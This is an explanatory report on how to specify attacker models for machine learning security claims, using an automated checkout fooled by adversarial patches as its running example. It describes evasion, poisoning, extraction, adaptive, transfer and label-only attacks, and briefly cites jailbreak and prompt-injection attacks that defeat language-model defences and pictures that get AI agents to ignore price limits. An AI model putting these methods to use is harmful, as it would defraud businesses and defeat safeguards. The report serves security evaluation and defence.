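# Attacker models and attack-potential ratings for machine learning components

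## What an adversarial security claim has to say about the attacker

Attacker models and attack-potential ratings are two ways of describing the attackers that a machine learning system can withstand. An attacker model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and capability. An attack-potential rating scores the effort an attack needs. These ratings come from Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, and standards bodies are now adapting them to deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples. Developers, buyers and regulators need such descriptions because the word "secure" doesn't specify the attacker, and a system that withstands one attacker may fail against another.

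The target of these attacks is a machine learning component, meaning the trained model and its immediate input and output processing. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, attacked such a component in a mock-up of an unstaffed shop, where a camera recognises the goods. Their main target was YOLO v5, a widely used object detector. It lays a grid over the camera picture and proposes boxes that might contain something, scoring each box on whether an object is there and which item it is. A clean-up step then drops any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one, leaving a list of goods. The camera, the price list, the payment terminal and any scale under the counter are parts of the larger product that lie outside the component.

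Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argued in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that developers should defend the surrounding IT system as well as the model. For example, if a camera mistakes a bottle of wine for a carton of milk, a scale might catch the error. The product would then have resisted the attack even though the component failed, so a security claim has to state whether it covers the component or the product.

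### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

Evasion means changing an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. For example, a spammer might reword a message until the filter lets it through.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the training process so that the resulting model misbehaves. In an example from Berghoff and colleagues, the attacker adds pictures of stop signs with yellow sticky notes to the training set and labels the pictures "speed limit 100". The trained model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly and passes the usual tests, but it mistakes any stop sign with a yellow note for a speed limit sign.

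*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the American standards agency NIST, defines model extraction as an attempt to extract information about a model, such as its architecture or learned parameters. A firm that sends thousands of photographs to a rival's recognition service and trains its own model on the answers has extracted a working copy. The copy may be the attacker's goal, or the attacker may use it to prepare an evasion attack.

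### Why nobody can test "the model is robust"

An adversarial security claim is a statement that a component keeps a stated property while someone is deliberately attacking it. An accuracy claim, by contrast, is about performance on ordinary inputs. On ordinary test pictures of snacks, the YOLO v5 detector in the mock shop reached a mean average precision of 0.996, where 1 is perfect. A tester can check a figure like that by photographing a fair sample of goods and counting the mistakes. But an attacker looks for one input that fails, and the accuracy figure gives almost no information about how hard that input will be to find. Testing a security claim requires someone to play the attacker, so the tester first needs to know which attacker the claim covers.

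An adversarial security claim has the form "no attacker in group A, using attacks of kind B, can make the property fail". "The model is robust" specifies neither A nor B. If A includes everyone and B includes every attack, the claim is false, because a shopper can beat any camera by sliding a wine bottle inside an empty milk carton. The claim is true but useless if A includes only people with no skill. Na and colleagues tried patches of random noise, which take no skill to make, and the snack detector mistook a product for the one the attacker intended in 0.1% of cases. Useful claims lie between these extremes, and a tester cannot guess which one the developer meant.

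Cryptographers can partly avoid this difficulty by proving some algorithms secure under stated conditions. Such a proof also covers attacks that nobody has yet invented. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for the machine learning algorithms in wide use, and that most defences have only experimental support. The evidence for a security claim is therefore largely a record of failed attacks, and its strength depends on who attempted them and what they had to work with.

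### The checkout

Suppose a supermarket has an automated checkout. The shopper puts goods on a counter, a colour camera photographs them, and a detector trained on the shop's range identifies each item. The screen shows the names and prices, and the shopper pays. The checkout has no scale, and nobody is watching. A dishonest shopper prints a small coloured pattern, called an adversarial patch, and sticks it on an expensive bottle of wine so that the detector identifies the bottle as a cheap carton of milk.

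Both researchers and standards writers have used this example. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, chose checkouts partly because groceries already carry stickers and tags, so an extra one is unlikely to be noticed. Their patches covered 0.38% of the image. Hofman, Giloni and colleagues (2023), in *X-Detect*, fitted a shopping cart with two web cameras and filmed 1,700 videos of expensive products with patches on them being placed in it. The example of wine passing for milk comes from their paper. More recently, ISO/IEC used an automated cashier as an example in its proposal for standard 25959, on attack potential in deep learning.

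It is also realistic to assume that the checkout has no scale. According to Na and colleagues, Amazon replaced the depth cameras and weight sensors in its cashierless shops with ordinary colour cameras in 2023 to save money. Without a second sensor, the checkout's security depends much more on the machine learning component.

### One claim, two shoppers

Suppose the developer of the checkout advertises that it "resists black-box evasion attacks", meaning attacks by someone with little or no knowledge of the model. This claim is more informative than "robust", but two quite different shoppers would count as black-box attackers.

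The one-visit shopper has never used the checkout. At home, this person trains a detector of a different design from the shop's on pictures of groceries, then adjusts a patch until that detector classifies wine as milk. The shopper then makes a single trip to the shop, hoping the patch will work on its detector too.

The regular customer comes in every day for weeks, puts items under the camera one at a time and writes down what the screen shows. The customer uses those results to train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the shop's detector, and designs the patch using the surrogate. The regular customer has seen no more of the model's code or parameters than the one-visit shopper has. Vassilev and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who has minimal knowledge and may or may not be able to query the model, so both shoppers qualify.

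Na and colleagues ran close equivalents of both attacks on the same detectors, adding the patches digitally to test pictures. The table gives the share of cases in which the detector no longer detected the real product and reported the attacker's chosen product instead. Each range covers two starting patterns for the patch.

| How the attacker makes the patch | Snack detector | Fruit detector |
|---|---|---|
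| Prints random noise | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Designs it on a different detector, without consulting the target (one-visit shopper) | 0.4–0.5% | 1.2–1.3% |
| Designs it on a surrogate that learned from the target's answers (regular) | 4.6–5.8% | 9.2–10.4% |
| Designs it on the target itself | 17.6–18.0% | 21.2–23.4% |

If the shop counts an attack as stopped when it works less than 5% of the time, the fruit detector stops the one-visit shopper but not the regular. The gap widens if attackers can choose what their item should pass for. On the three fruits easiest to imitate, the one-visit method reached a success rate of 3.0% and the regular's method reached 25.6%. The claim's wording is loose enough that a developer who had tested only the one-visit method could print it in good faith, and a customer who had the regular in mind could call it false.

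The table does not cleanly measure how much repeated queries help an attacker. The regular's surrogate was a larger version of YOLO v5, the same family as the target, while the one-visit shopper used a detector of a different design. Some of the gap between them probably comes from that difference. The surrogates were also trained on the same product image datasets as the target, which most shoppers would not have. The claim still fails, because its wording rules out neither attacker.

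Results from the shopping cart study make the label look even less precise. Hofman and colleagues designed patches with full knowledge of one detector, then tried them on others to imitate attackers who knew less. The share of successful attacks fell from 80% with full knowledge to 28% with none. The attacker with no knowledge is much like the one-visit shopper, who succeeded about 1% of the time in the mock shop. The two experiments used different products, detectors and definitions of success. The cart study counted an attack if the item passed for any of a group of cheap products, which would be enough for a thief, while the mock shop required one particular product.

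### What the scope statement covers

The remedy is a scope statement, the part of a claim that lists the attackers, attacks, conditions and period it covers. An attacker model specifies the attackers. For the checkout, it would have to specify, among other things, how many items a shopper may scan before making the real attempt.

The entry for attacks needs as much care, because "evasion" covers both making the detector misname a product, such as wine as milk, and making it miss the product entirely. When Na and colleagues used the one-visit method to hide products, it succeeded in roughly 50–56% of cases. Random noise succeeded in 34–39%, since any patch covers part of the product. The one-visit shopper therefore almost always fails at misnaming products but succeeds about half the time at hiding them. A developer who wants credit for resisting misnaming has to explicitly exclude hiding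 from the claim.

Conditions include light, camera angle and patch size. Na and colleagues had full access to the detector while designing their patches, which they printed and tested in front of a real camera. They got the detector to mistake one product for another in about 10% of video frames, roughly half the rate for digital pictures, although they tried fewer products in the physical test. Hofman and colleagues noticed that the speed at which the shopper put the item into the cart also mattered. A claim based on tests under bright overhead light does not apply to a dim corner of the shop.

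The period a security claim covers matters because attackers learn. Berghoff and colleagues observed in 2020 that attackers who adapt to a defence may get around any single defence published up to then. A defence that held against last year's attacks may therefore fail against newer ones.

### How Common Criteria handles the same problem

Security evaluators had to specify the attacker long before adversarial patches existed. A group of governments developed the Common Criteria, now the international standard ISO/IEC 15408, to make independent evaluations comparable. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, gives the method that evaluators follow.

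An evaluation starts from a security target, a document that the product's developer normally prepares. It identifies the target of evaluation (TOE), which is whatever the evaluation covers. According to the introductory part of Common Criteria (2022), a TOE may be a whole product or only part of one, but nobody should present an evaluation of the part as an evaluation of the whole. The checkout's developer could choose the recognition component alone as the TOE, or could include the scale and the payment terminal.

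The security target then lists threats, each consisting of an asset, a threat agent and something harmful that the agent does to the asset. For the checkout, the asset might be the correct bill, the agent a shopper, and the harmful act sticking on a patch. The developer can also describe the agent's expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. One of the standard's examples is already a small attacker model, describing a hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment who is paid to copy confidential files.

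The developer also lists assumptions about the surroundings, such as that shoppers cannot reach the server that holds the model. Evaluators accept these as true and do not test them, though they may object to an unrealistic one. An assumption can therefore greatly narrow what a claim covers. If the developer assumes that the server is out of reach, the evaluation excludes an attacker who copies the model and designs a patch at leisure, however easy the copying may be in a particular shop. Common Criteria also takes the statement of the security problem, including the choice of threats, as given and leaves the process of arriving at it out of scope. An evaluation could therefore be sound but have no bearing on patches if the security target dealt only with network intruders.

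An independent laboratory then examines the TOE against the security target. It studies the design, runs tests and looks for weaknesses, partly by searching public sources for known attacks. For a deep learning product, this means searching a very large number of research papers, a problem raised in the ISO/IEC proposal. The laboratory judges whether an attacker of a specified strength could succeed, and does not have to show that every known attack fails. It measures strength as attack potential, a sum over five factors such as time and expertise. A weakness that only a stronger attacker could exploit counts as a "residual vulnerability", and the product can pass with such weaknesses still in it.

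The laboratory sends its pass or fail verdict, with a report, to the authority that runs the scheme in that country. A certificate records only that a particular version of the TOE met its security target, so readers have to read the security target to learn what the product withstands. The newest edition of the introductory part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), repeats the previous edition's warning that an evaluation has meaning only in the context of the properties and methods that the evaluators used.

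A certificate also applies only to a specific version of a product. *What happens when a certified product changes?*, from the CC Users Forum, gives the example of a product that moves from version 1.0 to 1.0.1 and is no longer covered by its certificate. A separate process, Assurance Continuity, deals with changes, and some national schemes allow for updates. That may be enough for a smart card. But a supermarket adds new products daily, as Hofman and colleagues note, and a checkout that has to retrain its detector for each one would no longer match its certified version almost as often.

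## What the attacker knows: white-box, gray-box and black-box

The label "black-box" fitted both the one-visit shopper and the regular customer because neither had seen the inside of the shop's detector. The term comes from software testing, where a tester who can read a program's code treats it as a see-through ("white") box, and one who sees only its inputs and outputs treats it as a black box. In machine learning, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, and a gray-box attacker knows more than a black-box attacker but not everything.

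### Why it helps to know the weights

A neural network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned during training, often many millions of them. An attacker with a copy of the weights can calculate how the output will respond to a small change in any pixel without running any trials on the deployed system. The full set of these responses is called the gradient.

The fast gradient sign method is one of the simplest attacks that use it. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a catalogue of test methods from a European standards body, gives the formula for an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer *t*, such as "milk":

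x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

Here x is the original picture and x′ the altered one. J(x, t) is the loss, a number that shrinks as the model gets closer to answering *t*, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient. The attacker shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever reduces the loss. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, repeats the step many times while keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

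A toy detector illustrates the advantage of knowing the model. Suppose it scores a picture for "milk" by multiplying each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +1 or −1 and adding up the results. An attacker who knows the weights raises the pixels with weight +1 by ε and lowers the others by ε, so the score rises by 10,000ε. An attacker who guesses the directions at random gets about half of them wrong, so the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by only about 100ε (√10,000 × ε), as often down as up. Real networks are more complicated, but in the mock shop too, patches designed on the target itself worked far more often than random noise.

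### Four official definitions

In the NIST terminology of Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker has "full knowledge about the ML system", including the training data, the architecture (how the network's layers fit together) and the hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses, such as how fast the model learns). A black-box attacker has "minimal, and sometimes no knowledge at all". Gray-box covers the wide range in between. For example, a gray-box attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

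Three other bodies define white-box, gray-box and black-box differently. They include Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), in *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), and the Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, in its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), a manual for people who test AI systems by attacking them.

| Guidance | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box |
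|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Everything, including training data, architecture and hyperparameters | Anything in between | Minimal or no knowledge, with or without queries |
| BSI | Architecture, training setup and defences | Part of the architecture or training setup | Only the model's outputs |
| ETSI | "Full knowledge": the test needs the model's internals | No such category | "Zero knowledge": the test does not need them |
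| Japan AI Safety Institute | The tester has "sufficient" knowledge of the system | The tester has partial knowledge | The tester has no prior knowledge |

The rows classify different things. NIST and the BSI classify attackers, ETSI classifies test techniques, and the Japanese guide classifies testers. A laboratory might receive the complete model from its developer but use it only to check whether an adversarial patch made on another detector also works on this one. The tester would then be white-box, even though the test represents a black-box attacker. A certificate that mentioned "white-box testing" could mean that either the tester or the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

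The guidance is also inconsistent about whether a white-box attacker must have the training data. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights but keeps the training pictures private, and an attacker downloads the weights. Under NIST's general definition this attacker is gray-box, because the training data are missing. But in their chapter on evasion, Vassilev and colleagues describe the white-box attacker as someone with full knowledge of the architecture and parameters, which makes the same attacker white-box. ETSI's catalogue supports the second definition, because it lists Fast Feature Fool under full knowledge, and that technique needs the model's internal signals but no training data. The second definition is also more useful for evasion, because the formula above requires the weights but not the training pictures.

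ETSI has no gray-box category, so it has to class some well-informed attackers as zero-knowledge. It does this for every attack that uses a surrogate model. The regular customer in the mock shop would be classed this way, even though the surrogate in that attack shared the target's model family and training pictures. Under NIST's definition, someone who knew that much in advance would be gray-box.

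ETSI's zero-knowledge list also includes universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a model on almost any picture. The method it gives for making them uses DeepFool, which is on its full-knowledge list. Both entries can be right if the attacker runs DeepFool on one model and tries the resulting pattern on another, but then the label depends on which of the two models it refers to.

### The separate things an attacker can know

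The three labels began as shorthand for which parts of a system the attacker knows. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2018), a review of ten years of research, divides this knowledge into the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge (white-box) knows all four. An attacker with limited knowledge (gray-box) typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm but not the data or the parameters. Even an attacker with zero knowledge (black-box) knows what the system is for, and so has some idea of which changes might matter. For example, a thief can guess that a checkout camera responds to packaging.

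*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) advises researchers who propose a defence to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The BSI asks developers for the same three things. A white-, gray- or black-box label gives only a rough idea of the attacker's knowledge and doesn't specify the goal or capability. A fuller description for the checkout would cover at least six items.

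| Item | What a thief at the checkout gains from it |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Can build a surrogate of the same design |
| Weights | Can calculate the gradient |
| Training data | Can train a surrogate that makes similar mistakes |
| Feature processing | Knows, for example, that the system shrinks each picture, which wipes out fine detail in a patch |
| Defence | Can design the patch to get past it |
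| Decision threshold | Knows how confident the detector must be before it reports "milk" |

Feature processing matters most where software summarises the raw input before the model receives it. Vassilev and colleagues mention cybersecurity, finance and healthcare as examples. If a malware detector checks only which system functions a program calls, an attacker who doesn't know this may rewrite everything else without changing the result. The decision threshold doesn't appear by name in any of the four definitions. An attacker who knows it can stop adjusting a patch once it is just good enough, or leave a margin for bad light.

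If the attacker either has or lacks each item, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations. One is full knowledge and one is no knowledge, so the other 62 are gray-box. Some are far-fetched, such as having the weights without knowing the architecture, since the weights are then of little use. But partial knowledge of an item, such as the detector's family but not its size, adds many more. Gray-box therefore includes both an attacker who knows only the decision threshold and one who knows everything except the threshold.

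*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a piece of Japanese guidance, lists what each attack requires instead of labelling it white-box, gray-box or black-box. Its table has three kinds of entry for evasion: the ability to submit an input, a massive number of queries, or access to the model's internal information. A thief with one visit and no inside help is limited to the first. The last entry is coarse, because "internal information" could mean the architecture, the weights or both.

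### Attackers who don't fit the labels

Many developers fine-tune a public model, meaning that they continue its training on their own data. Suppose the checkout's detector has 20 million weights and its developer retrained only the last 200,000 on the shop's goods. An attacker who identifies the public original has 99% of the weights. NIST's definition classes this attacker as gray-box, along with people who know far less. The obvious attack is to design a patch using the public original and hope that it also works on the shop's version. ETSI would class this attack as zero knowledge.

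The BSI handles this case better by rating the risk according to where the model came from: low for a custom architecture trained in-house, medium for a public architecture retrained locally, and high for a publicly available model. It also points out that transfer attacks succeed more often when the surrogate's architecture resembles the target's.

An attacker may also know the defence but not the weights. For example, the checkout's brochure might advertise that two different detectors examine every picture and that the machine calls an attendant if they disagree. A thief who reads the brochure can train two surrogates and adjust a patch until both output "milk". The BSI's scheme lists defences only under white-box, and its gray-box category refers to the architecture and training setup, about which the thief knows nothing. Gray-box is therefore a poor fit for this attacker, and black-box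 leaves out the knowledge of the defence that makes the attack possible.

An attacker who has the model's weights but does not know about a defence, such as a second detector, used to count as white-box. According to the BSI, the term at first meant knowing everything about the target model, and it included knowledge of the defence only after researchers developed attacks that adapt to defences. An older paper that reports a successful defence against white-box attackers may therefore have tested it against attackers who did not know it was there.

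A label can also go out of date after the sale. Suppose the detector runs on a computer inside the checkout, and a thief buys the same machine second-hand. The thief starts as a black-box attacker who knows nothing about the weights. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) lists side-channel attacks, in which someone with access to the hardware observes or interferes with it while it runs. One entry, which refers to *BarraCUDA: Edge GPUs do Leak DNN Weights* by Horvath and colleagues (2025), covers the leakage of image-recognition models from graphics chips and requires only physical access to the device. A thief with the skill to do this ends up with the weights. The developer has to decide whether the claim covers what attackers know on the first day or what they could find out. Common Criteria takes the second approach, scoring how hard the necessary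 knowledge is to obtain.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence in place. Suppose the developer adds a filter that rounds every colour in the picture to one of eight shades before the picture reaches the detector. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded shade, so the calculated gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method has no direction to follow. A tester who tried only standard attacks would see them fail and might conclude that the filter works.

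The filter blocked the tester's gradient calculation but did not correct the detector's weaknesses, so an attacker who knows about the filter can get around it. The attacker runs the picture through the filter but calculates the gradient as if the filter had changed nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but often good enough to guide the attack. This is a simple version of a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Vassilev and colleagues report that the technique defeated several defences that worked by masking the gradient.

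Many published defences have failed against attacks of this kind. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then designed attacks for each of thirteen recent defences from leading machine learning conferences. They circumvented all thirteen, although the defences' inventors had tried to test against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen partly to teach the method, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail in general. But it does mean that a developer's own adaptive test is weak evidence unless someone else has also tried hard to break the defence.

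Newer defences for language models have done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined twelve defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in text that the model reads. Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve. The methods included random search and attempts by human testers, neither of which requires the weights. An attack can therefore be adaptive without being white-box, a distinction that NIST loses by including adaptive attacks in its definition of white-box.

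A few defences have held up better. Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacks during training and teaches the model the right answers to them, and two approaches that can offer proofs of robustness. One of these, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and reports the model's most common answer. For some inputs, the developer can then show that no change below a certain size will alter that answer. This guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, so the white-box, gray-box and black-box labels don't matter within its limits. But it covers only part of the test data and only changes that are small overall, and a bright sticker on a wine bottle may be too large a change.

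### Should every claim assume a white-box attacker?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Many security researchers apply the same rule to machine learning and assume a white-box attacker, who knows the whole model. An attacker can ignore extra information, so a component that resists every white-box attacker also resists every attacker who knows less but has the same powers otherwise. Its resistance also doesn't depend on keeping the model secret.

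It is reasonable to plan for leaks. The BSI warns that attackers who start with no knowledge often learn details over time. Some could steal the model file by breaking into a server. Kiribuchi and colleagues leave such theft out of their survey because it belongs to ordinary cybersecurity, and the BSI assumes that ordinary protections are in place. If a developer tests a component only against black-box attackers, its security may depend on a server that the test did not cover.

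Model weights are a poor equivalent of a cipher's secret key. Carlini and colleagues accepted in 2019 that a defence may rely on a secret if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Weights do badly on both conditions, since replacing them means training the model again and attackers can extract information about them through queries. Retraining may not even stop an existing attack, such as an adversarial patch made to fool a detector, because adversarial examples often transfer between models with different architectures or training data, as ETSI notes.

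Developers have reason to keep a model's weights secret. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends protecting the model because evasion succeeds more often when the attacker knows its parameters. Secrecy makes attacks harder, and the dispute is about how much credit a developer should take for it.

Those who object to always assuming full knowledge point out that real attackers have used methods that require no knowledge of the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using gradients. In 2020, people tried to fool the identity service ID.me by wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else, and a man in New Jersey later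 got past it with wigs as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models* (2023) compared the assumptions of academic research with survey answers from 271 people who work with AI in industry. Every kind of attacker assumed in the research was possible somewhere, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that is seldom available in practice. The paper describes its findings on public access as initial and says that real systems may be more exposed.

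The phishing evidence is also incomplete, because the researchers looked at samples about which the detector was unsure and would have missed any attack that made it confident in a wrong answer. Attackers also have little reason to calculate gradients while cropping still works. Once a developer blocks the simple tricks, the remaining attackers may be more sophisticated than those in the sample.

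Still, assuming full knowledge has drawbacks. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a shop that uses it to guard against thieves who have the weights may misidentify honest customers' groceries more often. A white-box success rate can also mislead a buyer about the most likely threat. For the snack detector, it was about 40 times the one-visit shopper's rate. Some developers cannot run a white-box test at all, because they rent their model from another company and reach it only over the internet.

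The BSI recommends testing at least the two extremes, a white-box attacker and one with no prior knowledge, to put upper and lower bounds on the component's resilience. Comparing the results also helps check whether the white-box test was strong enough. The colour-rounding filter would defeat a careless white-box test that relied on gradients, but an attacker who tried many patches and watched the screen might succeed. If the black-box attack does better, the white-box test was too weak, because its attacker could have used the same method.

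Running both tests also shows a developer how much of the protection comes from the model itself and how much from secrecy. For the snack detector, the developer could report a success rate of about 18% for a thief who has the weights and up to 0.5% for a one-visit shopper who doesn't. The report would state that the lower figure assumes the weights stay on a locked server, the detector is not a lightly retrained public model, and nobody can buy the machine second-hand.

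## What the attacker can ask the model: query access and feedback

The regular customer, unlike the one-visit shopper, can scan items and learn from the detector's answers before the real attempt. Each scan that the detector answers is a query, and the query budget is the number of queries an attacker may make.

Vassilev and colleagues list query access among an attacker's capabilities and treat knowledge separately. An attacker can have either without the other. For example, a former employee who copied the weights of a shop's checkout model knows everything about the model, but cannot query it at the checkout after being banned from the shop. Someone who buys the same type of checkout second-hand can query its model as often as they like, though they may know nothing about it.

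### The dimensions of query access

The size of the budget is only one of the things that matter. The table compares three attackers at the checkout.

| | One-visit shopper | Regular customer | Owner of a second-hand checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries before the real attempt | None | Perhaps 30 per visit | No limit |
| Feedback | None | Product name and price | Product name and price, possibly scores |
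| Can choose each query after seeing the last answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rate limit | Does not apply | About 20 seconds per item | Speed of the machine |
| Chance of being noticed while preparing | None | Grows with every cancelled scan | None |

Systems differ in how much feedback they give the attacker. One that returns full scores might report "wine 0.62, juice 0.21, milk 0.09". If a patch raises milk to 0.12, an attacker aiming for "milk" knows that the patch helps. A screen that displays only the top label shows "wine" both times. A gate that either opens or stays shut gives even less feedback, because a refusal doesn't reveal how the system classified the input.

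An attacker who sees each answer before choosing the next query can need far fewer queries. Suppose a patch works only above a certain strength, somewhere on a scale from 1 to 1,000. This attacker can try 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and find the threshold in about ten queries. An attacker who has to submit every picture in one batch needs about a thousand to be equally precise.

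In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) classified 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers in much finer detail than the usual labels do. They distinguished four kinds of access: the attacker can make no queries before the real attempt, or can make queries that return only the top label, scores for the top few labels, or all the scores. They also recorded how closely the attacker's data resembled the model's training data, on three levels, and whether the attacker had enough data to train a useful model.

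That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 kinds of black-box attacker, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. These 12 include an attacker they consider especially realistic, who has many roughly similar pictures from the internet but nothing from the model's training set. A developer who tests a component against well-known black-box attacks may therefore never test it against this attacker.

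One study found only one attack designed for interfaces that return the top few scores, although commercial services often work this way. The study developed a better one, but it still usually performed worse than an attack that used only labels. An attacker can ignore extra feedback, so this result reflects how little work had gone into attacks that use the top few scores. A tester should try label-only attacks even on an interface that returns scores.

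### Transfer from a surrogate

The one-visit shopper uses a transfer attack, which is designed on a surrogate model and then tried on the target. Such attacks often work because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. The attacker can prepare without querying the target, so rate limits don't slow the preparation and query monitoring can't detect it.

An attack's success depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) describes an attack that alters pictures to get AI agents to ignore price limits. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, it succeeded in 13% of cases with one surrogate, 16% with another, and 41% with both. Adding further surrogates raised the rate only to 45%. The attack also worked much better on models resembling its surrogates. It fooled a reference image encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers, in 82% of cases,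 and three other encoders in 39–52%.

Transfer attacks also work on recent commercial models. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), the best attacks reached success rates of at least 98% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but did less well on GPT-6 Luna. These models describe pictures in words, so the tester has to decide how closely a description must match the attacker's chosen picture for the attack to count as a success.

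The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded in 17.7% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 30.7% on Claude 4.7 under a strict rule that required a similarity score of 0.8. The two papers used different attacks and models, so the rule explains only part of the gap. But *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) compared two transfer attacks under a range of rules, and both succeeded less often as the rule became stricter. The strict figures are more relevant to the checkout, since a thief gains nothing if the detector mistakes the wine for another expensive drink.

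Even a transfer attack benefits from repeated attempts. Suppose a shopper prints 100 different patches, each with an independent 0.5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, so a claim about one attempt doesn't apply to a shopper who can make 100. The true chance would probably be lower than 39%, because real patches tend to fail on the same products.

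### Estimating the direction from scores

An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient without knowing the weights. The toy detector from earlier, for example, has 10,000 weights of +1 or −1. The attacker submits a picture, then brightens one pixel at a time and checks whether the score for "milk" rises or falls. After 10,001 queries, the attacker knows every weight and can raise the score by the full 10,000ε, where ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

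The attacker can use fewer queries by dividing the picture into 100 blocks of 100 pixels and brightening one block at a time. This takes 101 queries, about a hundredth of the number needed to test each pixel separately. If the weights are randomly arranged, they mostly cancel within a block, leaving a net effect of about 8 up or down. Shifting each block in whichever direction raises the score therefore adds about 800ε. That is 8% of what the attacker could achieve with full knowledge of the weights, but about eight times the typical effect of random guessing, which can also lower the score.

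Other score-based attacks make random changes and keep those that help. The Square Attack (2020) is one of the best known. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) gave it 500 queries per picture against two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It succeeded on 98% of pictures against ResNet-50 and 26% against ViT-B. Any wrong label counted as a success, and the attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which is easily visible.

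The success rate for a given number of queries depends on the attack as well as the model. Another attack in the same experiment succeeded against the second classifier on every picture within 500 queries, so the 26% doesn't show that this classifier can withstand that many.

### Searching the boundary with labels alone

Hiding the model's scores makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. A label-only attack looks for the decision boundary, the point at which the model's answer changes. The attacker starts with a change to the input large enough to produce a wrong answer and shrinks it until the right answer returns. The attacker then alters the pattern of the change slightly and checks whether a smaller change now produces a wrong answer. If it does, the attacker keeps the new pattern and repeats the process.

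The first such method, the Boundary Attack of 2017, needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later methods needed far fewer. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that recent black-box attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since further reduced the number of queries needed. In its tests on ResNet-50, each pixel could change by at most 5% of the brightness range. HopSkipJump, from 2020, succeeded on 6% of pictures within 50 queries and about 20% within 1,000. At the same limits, RayS, also from 2020, succeeded on 16.5% and 89.5%, and the new attack on 55% and 97.5%. The new attack does better partly because it starts from a pattern based on the picture itself instead of random noise.

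The attack also worked on image-labelling services from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga, with success rates of 75–100%. Successful attacks took about 20 queries on average, few enough for a shopper to make in one visit. Adversarially trained models were harder to fool. Within 1,000 queries, the attack succeeded about half the time against such a model trained on ImageNet and about a fifth of the time against one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images.

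These figures overstate the danger to the checkout in two ways. The attacker in the experiments controlled every pixel exactly, whereas a thief has to print a patch and hold it in front of a camera. The experiments also counted any wrong label as a success, whereas the thief needs the label of a cheap product. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a particular wrong label is harder, and Suya and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 queries when they tested such attacks.

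### Extracting a copy

The attacker can use queries to build a copy of the model (model extraction) rather than for the attack itself, then compute gradients on the copy without further queries. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who trained a substitute for Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned from it to get past the real one.

The attack that Chistyakova and Pautov developed combines extraction with transfer:

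1. The attacker collects about 300 pictures similar to the one under attack and has the target label them.
2. The attacker trains a small surrogate on those labels.
3. The attacker designs a change on the surrogate and tries it on the target.
4. If it fails, the attacker adds the failed picture and the target's answer to the training data, narrows the search to the area around the failed picture and trains the surrogate again.

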